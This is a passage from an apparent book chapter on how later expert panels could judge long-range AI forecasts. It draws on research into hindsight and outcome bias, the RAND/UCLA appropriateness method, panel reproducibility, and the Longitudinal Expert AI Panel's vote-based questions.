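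One of the failures is a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed before data collection. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, equivalent to about 55% on the scale above. Their preprint gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which isn't centred on 0.12, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

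The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, extended the experiment to depressive symptoms, as Seda and colleagues did. The two studies are similar enough that they may not be independent evidence. Still, a direct replication of that size should have found an effect of 0.60 if it existed. One plausible explanation is that the bias varies a good deal between populations and materials.

Meta-analyses have found that knowing the outcome has a modest effect on judgment. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of 0.39 when they left out effects that the original studies hadn't reported.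 The two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are the same size.

Both averages mix very different tasks. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that "almanac" questions, about facts such as the height of a mountain, can produce an unusually large effect. A panel judging AI forecasts won't be answering almanac questions, so the average may be somewhat too high for it. They also found that familiarity with the task changed the size of the bias, which gives organisers some reason to prefer specialists. But neither result suggests that specialists are immune to the bias, and the experiments on doctors are discouraging.

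### Rating a decision after seeing its result

Baron and Hershey (1988) named outcome bias and first tested it systematically in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They described decisions by doctors, patients and gamblers, along with how each had turned out, and asked people to rate the thinking behind the decision, the competence of the decision-maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In the first of the five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, some of them identical except for the result. They gave higher ratings when things had gone well, even though they said the outcome shouldn't count.

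In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated this experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each person read about one case, in which a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails.

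On paper, the decision to operate is a good one. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to people who survive the operation, the patient can expect almost 14 more years on average with it, compared with 10 without it. A judge learns nothing about the quality of the decision from the operation's result. But on a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's own decision 1.76 and 0.90. These effects (d = 1.10 and 0.77) were much larger than the typical hindsight effect, although the study used only one scenario, which may have been an especially strong one.

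Judges can make the same mistake with forecasts. Luck also affects the Brier score, but the score applies the same fixed rule to every forecaster, and the luck averages out over many questions. If a panel that knows the outcome also awards marks for quality, luck affects the result a second time, and no fixed rule determines how much.

Most people in the study by Aiyer and colleagues thought they should consider the outcome. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, although some may have been thinking of the possible outcomes the decision-maker had to weigh. Only 44 people said they probably or definitely shouldn't consider it, and even they rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Because that group is small, the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

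In this case, judges were harder on physicians than on patients after a failure but not after a success. A panel might judge a failed forecast more harshly or more leniently if it came from a machine than if it came from a person. Nobody tested this here. The organisers can avoid the question by hiding who made each forecast.

### Anaesthetists and emergency doctors

The closest experiment to a panel of professionals is by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The cases covered eight recognised types of complication, according to a summary of the same title from a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, 2011).

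They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Each reviewer saw only one version of any case. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 when it changed from permanent to temporary. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

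The effect was about 30 points even though these experts were judging work they did every day, from a file that described exactly what their colleague had done. If a panel rated forecasts as reasonable or unreasonable with a bias of that size, a system with surprising outcomes on 30% of its questions would have a share of "reasonable" ratings 6 points lower than an equally careful system with surprising outcomes on 10%.

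A shared bias can also make judges look more reliable. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* describes a related study in which pairs of anaesthetists independently reviewed the same insurance claims. Their agreement was fair to good for permanent injuries but only slight for temporary ones. Cooper notes that they may have agreed more about permanent injuries because reviewers are more inclined to find fault when the harm is permanent. Similarly, a 2040 panel might agree strongly about which forecasts were foolish because its members know which ones failed.

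A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in emergency medicine. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* tested 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. In three of four cases, they rated the same care significantly lower when told the outcome was bad than when told it was good or not told the outcome. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had defined beforehand as excellent care. This fits the idea that outcomes sway judges most when quality is debatable, but one case can't establish it.

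Aiyer and colleagues cite a study suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. Together with the effect of familiarity on hindsight bias, this makes it plausible that expertise helps somewhat, though the anaesthetists show that experts can still be substantially biased.

Hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look predictable after the fact, doesn't fully explain outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that the two biases independently affected how people evaluated a decision. A panel would need protection against both.

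### What debiasing achieved

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking people to ignore what they know achieves little. According to *I knew it all along*, hindsight bias persisted in a later study even though Fischhoff told people about it and instructed them to avoid it.

Making judges argue for the other outcomes is more promising. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who knew the answer tended to say they would have given it a higher probability than their uninformed colleagues gave it. When the researchers made people write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right, fewer showed this bias, though it didn't disappear. The method probably works because someone who knows the answer easily sees the evidence for it but has to make an effort to recall other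 evidence.

This would take a panel little effort. Before estimating how likely it had seemed in 2026 that AI would transform science by 2040, each member could write down the best reason anyone had at the time to expect the opposite of what happened. The members would have to work separately, since one persuasive colleague could otherwise supply everyone's reasons.

Drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they rate a decision seems to reduce outcome bias, according to work by Sezer and colleagues that Aiyer and colleagues report. The equivalent for forecasts would be to show the panel the forecaster's reasoning first. That would conflict with hiding the forecasts from the panel, and a fluent argument might bias the judges in another way.

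### Frozen files and judges who don't know

Organisers could instead give the panel a file of evidence that stops at the forecast date, but the panel members would still know what happened later. Fischhoff's experiments come close to testing this. Everybody read the same passage, which stopped before the outcome, and some people also read one sentence giving the outcome. That sentence biased their judgments even when he told them to ignore it.

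If staff assemble the file in 2040, they will choose documents knowing what happened, and Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that they will see the facts that led to that outcome as the important ones. A file about AI in science would probably be full of early breakthroughs if they compiled it after a success, and of warnings if they compiled it after a failure. The organisers should therefore collect the documents in 2026 and lock them away with the forecasts.

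Where possible, the surest protection is to keep the judges from knowing the outcome. Fischhoff reports five experiments in which, when people didn't know an event's outcome, whether it was in the past or the future made no difference to the probabilities they gave. On that evidence, a judge in 2040 who doesn't know what happened can stand in for a forecaster in 2026.

Judges will be unaware of the outcome only if the event is obscure. Fischhoff picked events familiar enough for people to answer intelligently, but not so familiar that they would know how the events ended. Organisers could find judges who had never heard whether a particular hospital network adopted a particular tool, but in 2040 they couldn't find a competent scientist who didn't know how AI had affected science. Anyone who had missed it would be unqualified to judge. Removing names and dates from the file wouldn't help for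 long, since a reader who saw a description of 2026 language models could guess the rest.

The questions can also give away an outcome. If a panel is asked about a small, little-known company, its members may suspect that something happened to it. Organisers can reduce this risk by taking every question from the list fixed in 2026, including the ones where nothing happened.

For famous questions, a simpler solution is to ask people before the outcome exists. Ten experts could read the file in 2026 and record how likely they think it is that AI will have transformed science by 2040. Their answers would be stored beside the AI system's forecast, and the 2040 panel would only have to say what happened. They would provide the contemporary baseline that Muehlhauser found missing from old forecasts, free of hindsight. The answers should serve only as a baseline, because scoring the system by its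 agreement with them would penalise it for forecasting better than the experts.

### Experts with forecasts of their own

The students and anaesthetists in these experiments had nothing to gain from any particular answer. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham suspect that hindsight bias comes mainly from how people think rather than what they want, so disinterested judges show it too. Members of a later panel may also have reputations at stake, because the people best qualified to judge AI in 2040 will include many who made public predictions about it in the 2020s.

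In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes several defences that political experts used when events contradicted their forecasts. One was that they had been almost right, because the predicted event had nearly happened. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 would have saved it if the plotters had been a little more competent. Another was that they were only early, and the event would still come. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more persuasive than did experts whose forecasts had come true, and they changed their underlying views less than they should have.

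These defences are sometimes right. A narrow escape is some evidence that a disaster had been likely, and a forecaster who gave it 30% may deserve more respect than the outcome suggests. But the experts applied the argument selectively, and few people whose forecasts come true volunteer that they were almost wrong.

The effect of members' own past predictions on a panel would depend on its task. When members estimate how likely an event had seemed, an expert who predicted it will tend to remember it as foreseeable, which adds to hindsight bias. An expert who predicted the opposite will want to call it a fluke, which counteracts that bias. The two effects might cancel in a balanced panel, but if most of the field was wrong in the same direction, most of the available judges will want to call the event a fluke.

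Self-interest can also affect judgments of whether something happened when the forecast is loosely worded. If nobody has defined "transform," an expert who said in 2026 that AI would transform science by 2040 could call a half-changed field transformed, while a colleague who had scoffed at the idea could see ordinary progress in the same laboratories.

A forecaster's claim to have been only early is easier to deal with than a claim to have nearly been right. Organisers can ask the same question for several dates, as ForecastBench does. If the dates are 2035, 2040 and 2045, a forecaster who was five years out loses points on one date and recovers some on the next, and the panel doesn't have to decide how much credit a late success deserves. Near misses have no such simple solution. The best precaution is probably to ask all prospective judges for their past predictions on the subject before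 choosing the panel.

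## What happens when several panels judge the same cases

Vetting the judges matters only if different judges would have reached different verdicts. Medical researchers have measured how often that happens by giving the same cases to several panels. Most of their work uses a procedure that the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed in the 1980s to find out how often doctors operate without good reason.

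### The RAND/UCLA method

Randomised trials rarely cover the exact combination of symptoms and test results a doctor faces. The RAND/UCLA method fills these gaps with expert judgment. According to *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), the organisers first review the evidence and list scenarios, each describing one kind of patient precisely. A scenario for heart surgery might specify severe chest pain despite the best drugs, disease in two arteries, a very positive stress test and a low surgical risk. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.

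The classic panel has nine members, though some have had as few as seven or as many as 15. Each member rates every scenario from 1 (the operation's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits) to 9 (the opposite). A 5 can mean either that the two are about equal or that the member can't judge. Members first rate the scenarios at home, without conferring. They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, who gives each of them a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's. After a discussion, they individually rate every scenario again. The moderator doesn't press for consensus, because the meeting is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding and fatigue.

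The verdict depends on the median of the final ratings, the middle one when they are ranked. An operation is appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3 and uncertain in between. It is also uncertain if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. A nine-member panel is usually said to disagree when at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9.

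Suppose the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median of 7 would make the operation appropriate, but three members are at the low end and five at the high end, so the verdict is uncertain. If the member who said 3 had said 4, the verdict would have been appropriate. In 1996, a Spanish panel on heart operations produced 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios, and in most of them a small shift by one or two members would have changed the verdict. The panel met again and changed some of its verdicts, nearly always in favour of operating.

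The rule for nine people is awkward for other panel sizes. A 15-member panel needs five ratings at each end, but so does a panel of 14 or 16. Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a measure that works for any size. It takes the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a threshold:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × |m − 5|

Here m is the midpoint between the two percentiles, and a gap wider than the threshold counts as disagreement. In the example, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the gap is 3.8 and the threshold is 3.4. Changing the 3 to a 4 narrows the gap to 3.2 and raises the threshold to 3.85, so the disagreement disappears, as it does under the older rule.

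A 2040 panel could copy most of this procedure, but letting members change the definitions would be risky. RAND/UCLA panels may change them during their meeting, and a Dutch panel on prostate treatment met beforehand to discuss them, which led to very little disagreement in the first round of ratings. If a 2040 panel adjusted the meaning of "transformed" until its members could agree, it would be answering a question that the forecaster never saw.

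### Three panels for each operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the procedure three times each for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each run they drew a new nine-member panel from lists of experts nominated by specialist societies. They used stratified random sampling to keep the panels similar, so the differences between the panels' verdicts come mostly from which experts happened to be chosen.

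| What the panels judged | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether revascularisation was inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Whether hysterectomy was inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |
| Whether revascularisation was necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |

The first two rows have almost the same kappa despite very different raw agreement because chance agreement also differs. The figures imply that the panels called revascularisation inappropriate in about one scenario in 18, and two panels answering at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time. For hysterectomy, the implied share is more than a third, and chance agreement is only about 54%.

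Fitch and colleagues consider the method less reliable for hysterectomy and suggest that panels do best when they have solid evidence, as they did for heart surgery. The raw agreement fits this, but the two kappas for inappropriate operations don't. Organisers therefore have fairly weak evidence for assuming that a well-documented question will produce a reliable panel.

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's verdicts to real patients who had undergone the operations. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means the harshest panel's share was about twice the most lenient panel's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the method may be useful for comparing groups of patients but shouldn't alone decide any individual's care.

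A twofold difference in how often two panels say yes would be enough to reverse a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose one panel says yes to 10% of a set of questions, and another panel, drawn from the same list of experts, says yes to 20%. A system that forecasts 10% on every question gets an average Brier score of 0.09 from the first panel and 0.17 from the second. One that always forecasts 20% gets 0.10 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the two panels' verdicts rank the systems in opposite orders.

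Panels can differ this much and still be informative. In 1984 a panel rated scenarios for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery, when only one randomised trial had been done. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and contradicted none, according to Fitch and colleagues. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations doctors performed, so the trials didn't test the panel's judgment on the rest. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviews the research on the method and reaches the conclusion in its title.

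### Estimating a panel's errors from disagreement

Parallel panels can also help estimate the panel's hit rate s and false-alarm rate f, which are needed to correct for panel errors. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) estimated these rates from the three panels' verdicts using maximum likelihood, which finds the error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable. Anchor questions are another way to estimate them.

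| What the panels judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether revascularisation was inappropriate | 68% | 1% |
| Whether hysterectomy was inappropriate | 89% | 14% |
| Whether revascularisation was necessary | 94% | 3% |

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. A simple version of the calculation assumes that the panels have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. If p is the share of scenarios where the true answer is yes, the panels should all say yes with probability

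ps³ + (1 − p)f³

and should all say no with probability

p(1 − s)³ + (1 − p)(1 − f)³

A similar formula gives the chance that exactly two say yes. The three observed shares are then enough to solve for the three unknowns. The published hysterectomy figures fit this simple version well. With a hit rate of 89%, a false-alarm rate of 14% and 30% of scenarios truly inappropriate, two panels should agree 77% of the time, which is the average agreement rate Shekelle and colleagues observed.

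They used the estimates to correct earlier studies, and concluded that these had overestimated unnecessary hysterectomies and underestimated unnecessary revascularisations. If a panel classes 20% of each procedure as inappropriate, the formula for correcting a share of yes verdicts lowers the figure to (0.20 − 0.14)/0.75, or 8%, for hysterectomy and raises it to (0.20 − 0.01)/0.67, or about 28%, for revascularisation.

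These error rates would also distort forecasts in opposite directions. For an event with a true probability of 10%, the best-scoring forecast would be about 21% with the hysterectomy panel's error rates and 8% with the revascularisation panel's. The panels' error rates differed even though both used the same method, so organisers can't apply one panel's error rates to a panel that judged a different subject.

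This approach can't detect mistakes that all the panels share, because the calculation counts whatever they agree on as true. In practice, it measures how far one panel departs from what many similar panels would say. Anchor questions can reveal a shared mistake, so it is better to use both methods if the organiser has the resources.

### Changing the mix of specialists

Shekelle and colleagues kept their panels similar, but other researchers have studied how the mix of experts affects ratings. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) compared ratings within a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Three members were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation, and six were other doctors. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the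 others' 4.5. On the 221 scenarios that the panel also rated for whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

A half-point gap doesn't change most verdicts, but it can change those for scenarios near the boundary between uncertain and appropriate. Herrin and colleagues found that the surgeons agreed more closely with the guidelines of their own professional societies, which explained why the panel had differed so much from those guidelines. The combined ratings had hidden a division between two groups of doctors. But there were only three surgeons, so one enthusiast could account for much of the gap.

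Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain, one of medical doctors and chiropractors and the other of chiropractors only. Both panels found manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to find it appropriate. Part of this difference could be chance, since Shekelle's panels differed even with the same mix of specialties. But Fitch and colleagues cite other studies with the same pattern, in which doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then general practitioners.

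None of this shows which group is right. Surgeons may overrate surgery, or they may have seen benefits that the others haven't. But the choice of judges partly decides the verdict, and the organisers make that choice before anyone looks at the evidence. Fitch and colleagues recommend mixed panels, and advise against including domineering people or those with rigid views. In a field as contentious as AI, applying this advice strictly could exclude many of the best-informed candidates.

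### Panels that decide what was true

The 2040 panel would have to say what happened, which is closer to diagnosis than to the RAND/UCLA panels' task of judging what doctors should do. Researchers who develop a test for depression need to know which patients are depressed, but no measure of depression is free of error. They therefore ask experts to review several sources of information about each patient and agree on a best estimate, and they score the new test against that estimate.

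In one version of this, called LEAD (Longitudinal Expert All Data), experts wait while the patient's history unfolds, then diagnose from everything on record rather than from a single interview. Waiting helps with bipolar disorder, for example. A patient who comes to a clinic with severe low mood may seem to have ordinary depression, and experts who review the whole record can correct that impression if a manic episode follows a year later.

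LEAD is the closest working model of a later panel because events happen in the same order. A test or a doctor gives an early answer, evidence accumulates, experts study all of it, and researchers score the early answer against the experts' conclusion. In the AI version, the stored forecast replaces the early test, and the file on how laboratories work by 2040 replaces the patient's record. In both cases the experts have seen what came next, an advantage that RAND/UCLA panels don't have over the doctors they judge.

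A patient who turns out to have bipolar disorder probably already had it at the first interview, so an early diagnostic test could in principle be right every time. Even a perfect forecaster in 2026, by contrast, might have given a probability of 30% on the AI and science question. Psychiatrists also have published criteria for bipolar disorder, while nobody has any for "transformed". And if "all data" includes the result of the test under study, the experts may be biased towards it.

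It is often hard for outsiders to tell how good such panels are. In *The LEADING Guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2024) set out 20 standards for what researchers should report when they use expert panels, LEAD or a similar method from psychiatry called best-estimate diagnosis. They drafted the standards with help from a patient organisation for depression, revised them through two rounds of expert surveys and a consensus meeting, and had two researchers try them out. They then checked fifteen randomly chosen studies, which left between 18% and 58% of the standards unreported, 33% on average.

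The standards cover the length and design of the follow-up, the data, the experts and their procedures, and the validity of the result. All of these can change a verdict, so a reader of the fifteen studies would often have been unable to tell how much a verdict depended on the people who gave it. A later panel on AI forecasts would have even more reason to report these details, because almost nobody could repeat its work. A second set of forecasts would take another fourteen years, whereas another medical team can follow new patients for a year.

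### Who joins a panel and who stays

Organisers also can't choose their panel freely, since experts can refuse. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a useful case because its members will answer some of its own questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. They sought out people policymakers would be likely to consult, including the most-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts.

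Professional background mattered less than the medical studies might suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy were small and seldom statistically significant. Individual experts, however, differed a great deal. Disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. For example, a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. If the experts disagree this much when they judge the outcome, the verdict of a nine-person panel drawn from them would depend heavily on who was chosen. They may well agree more by then, because they will have sales figures to look at.

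People who accept an invitation may also hold different views from those who decline. Members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom regard AI as a grave danger, might be more willing to fill in a monthly survey about AI than busy engineers at AI companies. Pollsters correct for this kind of imbalance by giving more weight to members of groups that responded less.

Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 experts, 200 of whom work at AI companies. A hundred accept, including 10 from AI companies. Company staff are 20% of the people invited but 10% of those who joined, so each of their answers gets a weight of 20/10, or 2. Everyone else's answers get a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89. If 8 of the 10 company staff and 41 of the 90 others say that AI has transformed science, the unweighted result is 49% yes and the weighted result is 52%. Weighting therefore changes the majority verdict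 from no to yes and raises the score of a 30% forecast from 0.09 to 0.49. If the organisers score against the vote share instead, the forecast's score rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

Weighting can correct only for differences that the organisers have recorded. If the company staff who joined were more worried about AI than their colleagues who declined, doubling their weight would make the panel less representative. Doubling their weight also makes the result depend more on a few people. If one of the ten changed their mind, the total would move by two percentage points instead of one.

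Members also leave. If a panel of 339 lost a tenth of its members each year, it would have about 200 after five years, and those who stayed would probably be the ones most interested in the subject. Recruiting replacements keeps the panel from shrinking, but the new members then help judge questions written for the old ones. In its early waves, the panel asked experts to forecast which of three scenarios for AI progress the average member would choose in 2030, and the answer will depend partly on who is still a member then.

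One advantage of a large panel is that its organisers can run something like Shekelle's experiment without recruiting anyone else. They could divide 339 experts at random into 37 panels of nine, with six left over, and count how often the panels reach different verdicts. That would show how much a panel's verdict depends on which of these experts sit on it, but not how the whole group differs from the experts who never joined.

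### Reporting a split panel

Earlier in the chapter, nine ratings of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 led to a verdict of "uncertain" on an operation. Suppose instead that nine experts gave these ratings in 2040 when asked whether AI had transformed science, where 1 means certainly not and 9 means certainly. Three AI systems had forecast probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the Brier score of each forecast under four ways of reporting the panel's view.

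| What the organisers report | Answer | 30% forecast | 60% forecast | 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0.490 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Vote share, leaving out the member who said 5 | 0.625 | 0.106 | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| Average probability | 0.57 | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| No verdict, because the panel disagrees | none | no score | no score | no score |

In the average probability, a 1 counts as 0%, a 5 as 50% and a 9 as 100%, with equal steps in between. The 90% forecast scores best of the three under a majority verdict and worst under the average probability.

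A majority verdict is simple, but it hides the difference between a five-to-three split and a unanimous panel. A vote share shows the division, but two experts who lean slightly towards yes count as much as two who are certain. An average probability reflects how sure the experts are, but it depends on them using numbers in the same way. Giving no verdict is the most honest option when the panel is badly divided, but it removes the question from the results, so a system that was far too confident about murky questions would not be penalized.

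Scoring against the majority verdict instead of the vote share also changes what a system should forecast. Suppose 60% of qualified experts in the field would say yes, and the organisers draw a panel of nine at random. The best forecast is 60% if they score against the vote share, but 73% if they score against the majority, because that is how often at least five of the nine will say yes. With 101 judges it would be about 98%, so a forecaster scored against a majority needs to know the panel's size.

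Giving no verdict on closely split questions has the largest effect. If the organisers throw out every question on which at least three of the nine vote each way, they lose about 74% of questions like this one. On the questions that remain, the panel says yes 90% of the time, so a forecaster who expects to be scored only on those should answer 90%.

Organisers can store every panel member's individual answer so that anyone can recalculate the scores under a different rule. They still need to fix the main rule in advance, because otherwise, in 2040, they could look at the forecasts and votes and choose the rule under which their favourite system wins.

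## Pending questions that a panel will settle, and the problem of ambiguity

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have made forecasts that a later vote of the panel will settle. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked them what the panel would say about AI at the end of 2030. In spring 2026 it asked whether and when a majority would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, exists. The forecasters are people, not AI systems, but the voters will face much the same task as the 2040 panel. Readers began arguing about what one of the questions meant within days of the first results.

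### What the panel will vote on

The most disputed question describes three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

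In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches the progress made by then. The question concerns what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts if some system has it, works about as reliably as professionals did in 2025, and costs no more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same amount of time. In 2025 the forecasters had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario.

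The panel helped write another of the questions. In the first survey, members described in their own words what they saw as AI's main cognitive limitations. The institute's staff grouped the answers into seven limitations, including inaccuracy, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. The next survey asked what percentage of the panel's experts would call each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. In January 2031, the experts will vote "agree" or "disagree" on each.

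A limitation counts as serious if it still constrains the economic value or real-world impact of the best systems. Almost any flaw does that to some extent, so voters will have to decide how much constraint is enough. Some items also combine two limitations. The robotics item covers both poor handling of inputs beyond text and vision and poor movement through the physical world, so a voter who thinks AI has solved only the first problem has no obvious answer.

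A third survey asked what share of the experts will say that each of eight barriers, such as cost or restrictive regulation, significantly slowed AI adoption compared with popular expectations in 2025. This looks like the hardest question to vote on well. Voters will have to remember what people expected in 2025, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that later events will distort their memory. They will also have to imagine how quickly AI would have spread without each barrier, which nobody can observe.

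The institute decided not to resolve one question, which asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The staff considered the question inherently subjective and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best written reasoning. It's hard to see why "technology of the century" is less suitable for a panel vote than "rapid progress".

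Even without a vote, the Forecasting Research Institute can measure how opinions change. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members who had answered the question in 2025 answered it again nine months later. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Both groups became more impressed with AI, but the figures can't show which was closer to the truth in 2025.

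### How the institute decides what happened

Murphy and colleagues describe three ways of resolving the panel's questions. The institute prefers "ground truth", which means reputable data or research that it commissions with expert help. If the data are missing, it can ask the panel to estimate the current value on the resolution date, which the researchers call a nowcast. It may also experiment with "intersubjective" methods, which build an answer from the panel's forecasts and reward members according to how their answers compare with other people's. No question in the first three surveys uses this method.

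This scheme treats the 2030 vote on the three scenarios as ground truth. That is reasonable, because a forecast of a vote share can be checked once the votes are counted. However, the vote only records what the panel believed about AI, which could be wrong.

The institute uses small specialist panels for narrower disputes. One question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. If the people who solve one testify that AI gave them substantial help, five mathematicians from the relevant field will vote on whether the AI's part was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. At least five specialists from outside LEAP may have to decide whether companies made significant use of AI to discover particular drugs. These judges apply a written standard to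 one fact at a time, which is much easier than summing up several years of AI progress.

On the scenario question, by contrast, the forecasters will probably also be the voters. They have little reason to vote dishonestly to improve their own scores, because one vote on a panel of 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points. The greater risk is that members who predicted slow progress will sincerely believe that progress was slow, as Tetlock's political experts believed that their failed forecasts had nearly come true.

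Ground truth can also change. For a question on the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, forecasters saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the first baseline but about 4.4 times the second. If researchers publish no suitable study by the resolution date, the institute will ask the panel for a nowcast.

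It is hard to pay people for accurate nowcasts when there is no accurate figure to compare them with. One option is Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring, which would reward panel members for predicting what other members say. A member who believed the true figure was 30% but expected everyone else to say 20% would earn more by saying 20%. If several members had good evidence for 30% but each thought the others lacked it, the panel would report 20%.

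### The disputed 23%

In November 2025 the first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. The experts had instead estimated what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, and the paper presented their answers as probabilities.

Critics on an online forum complained that this wording left out the phrase "best matching", which lets a voter choose a scenario that fits reality badly as long as the other two fit worse. The institute accepted this almost at once. It took longer to accept their second complaint, that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. By early December it had changed the paper to report that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

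Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't, because some voters are easily impressed. Her best answer depends on what the organisers ask and how they score the answer.

| What the forecaster has to give | Best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will get the most votes | 23% |
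| The share of votes for "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The share of votes for "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

The third answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%. The average minimizes expected squared error, because squaring makes large misses count heavily. Its expected squared error is 0.087, compared with 0.113 for an answer of 20%. The median minimizes expected absolute error, the distance between forecast and result. Her median is 20%, since she gives that share a 77% chance. Answering 20% gives an expected absolute error of 16 percentage points, while answering 36% gives about 25.

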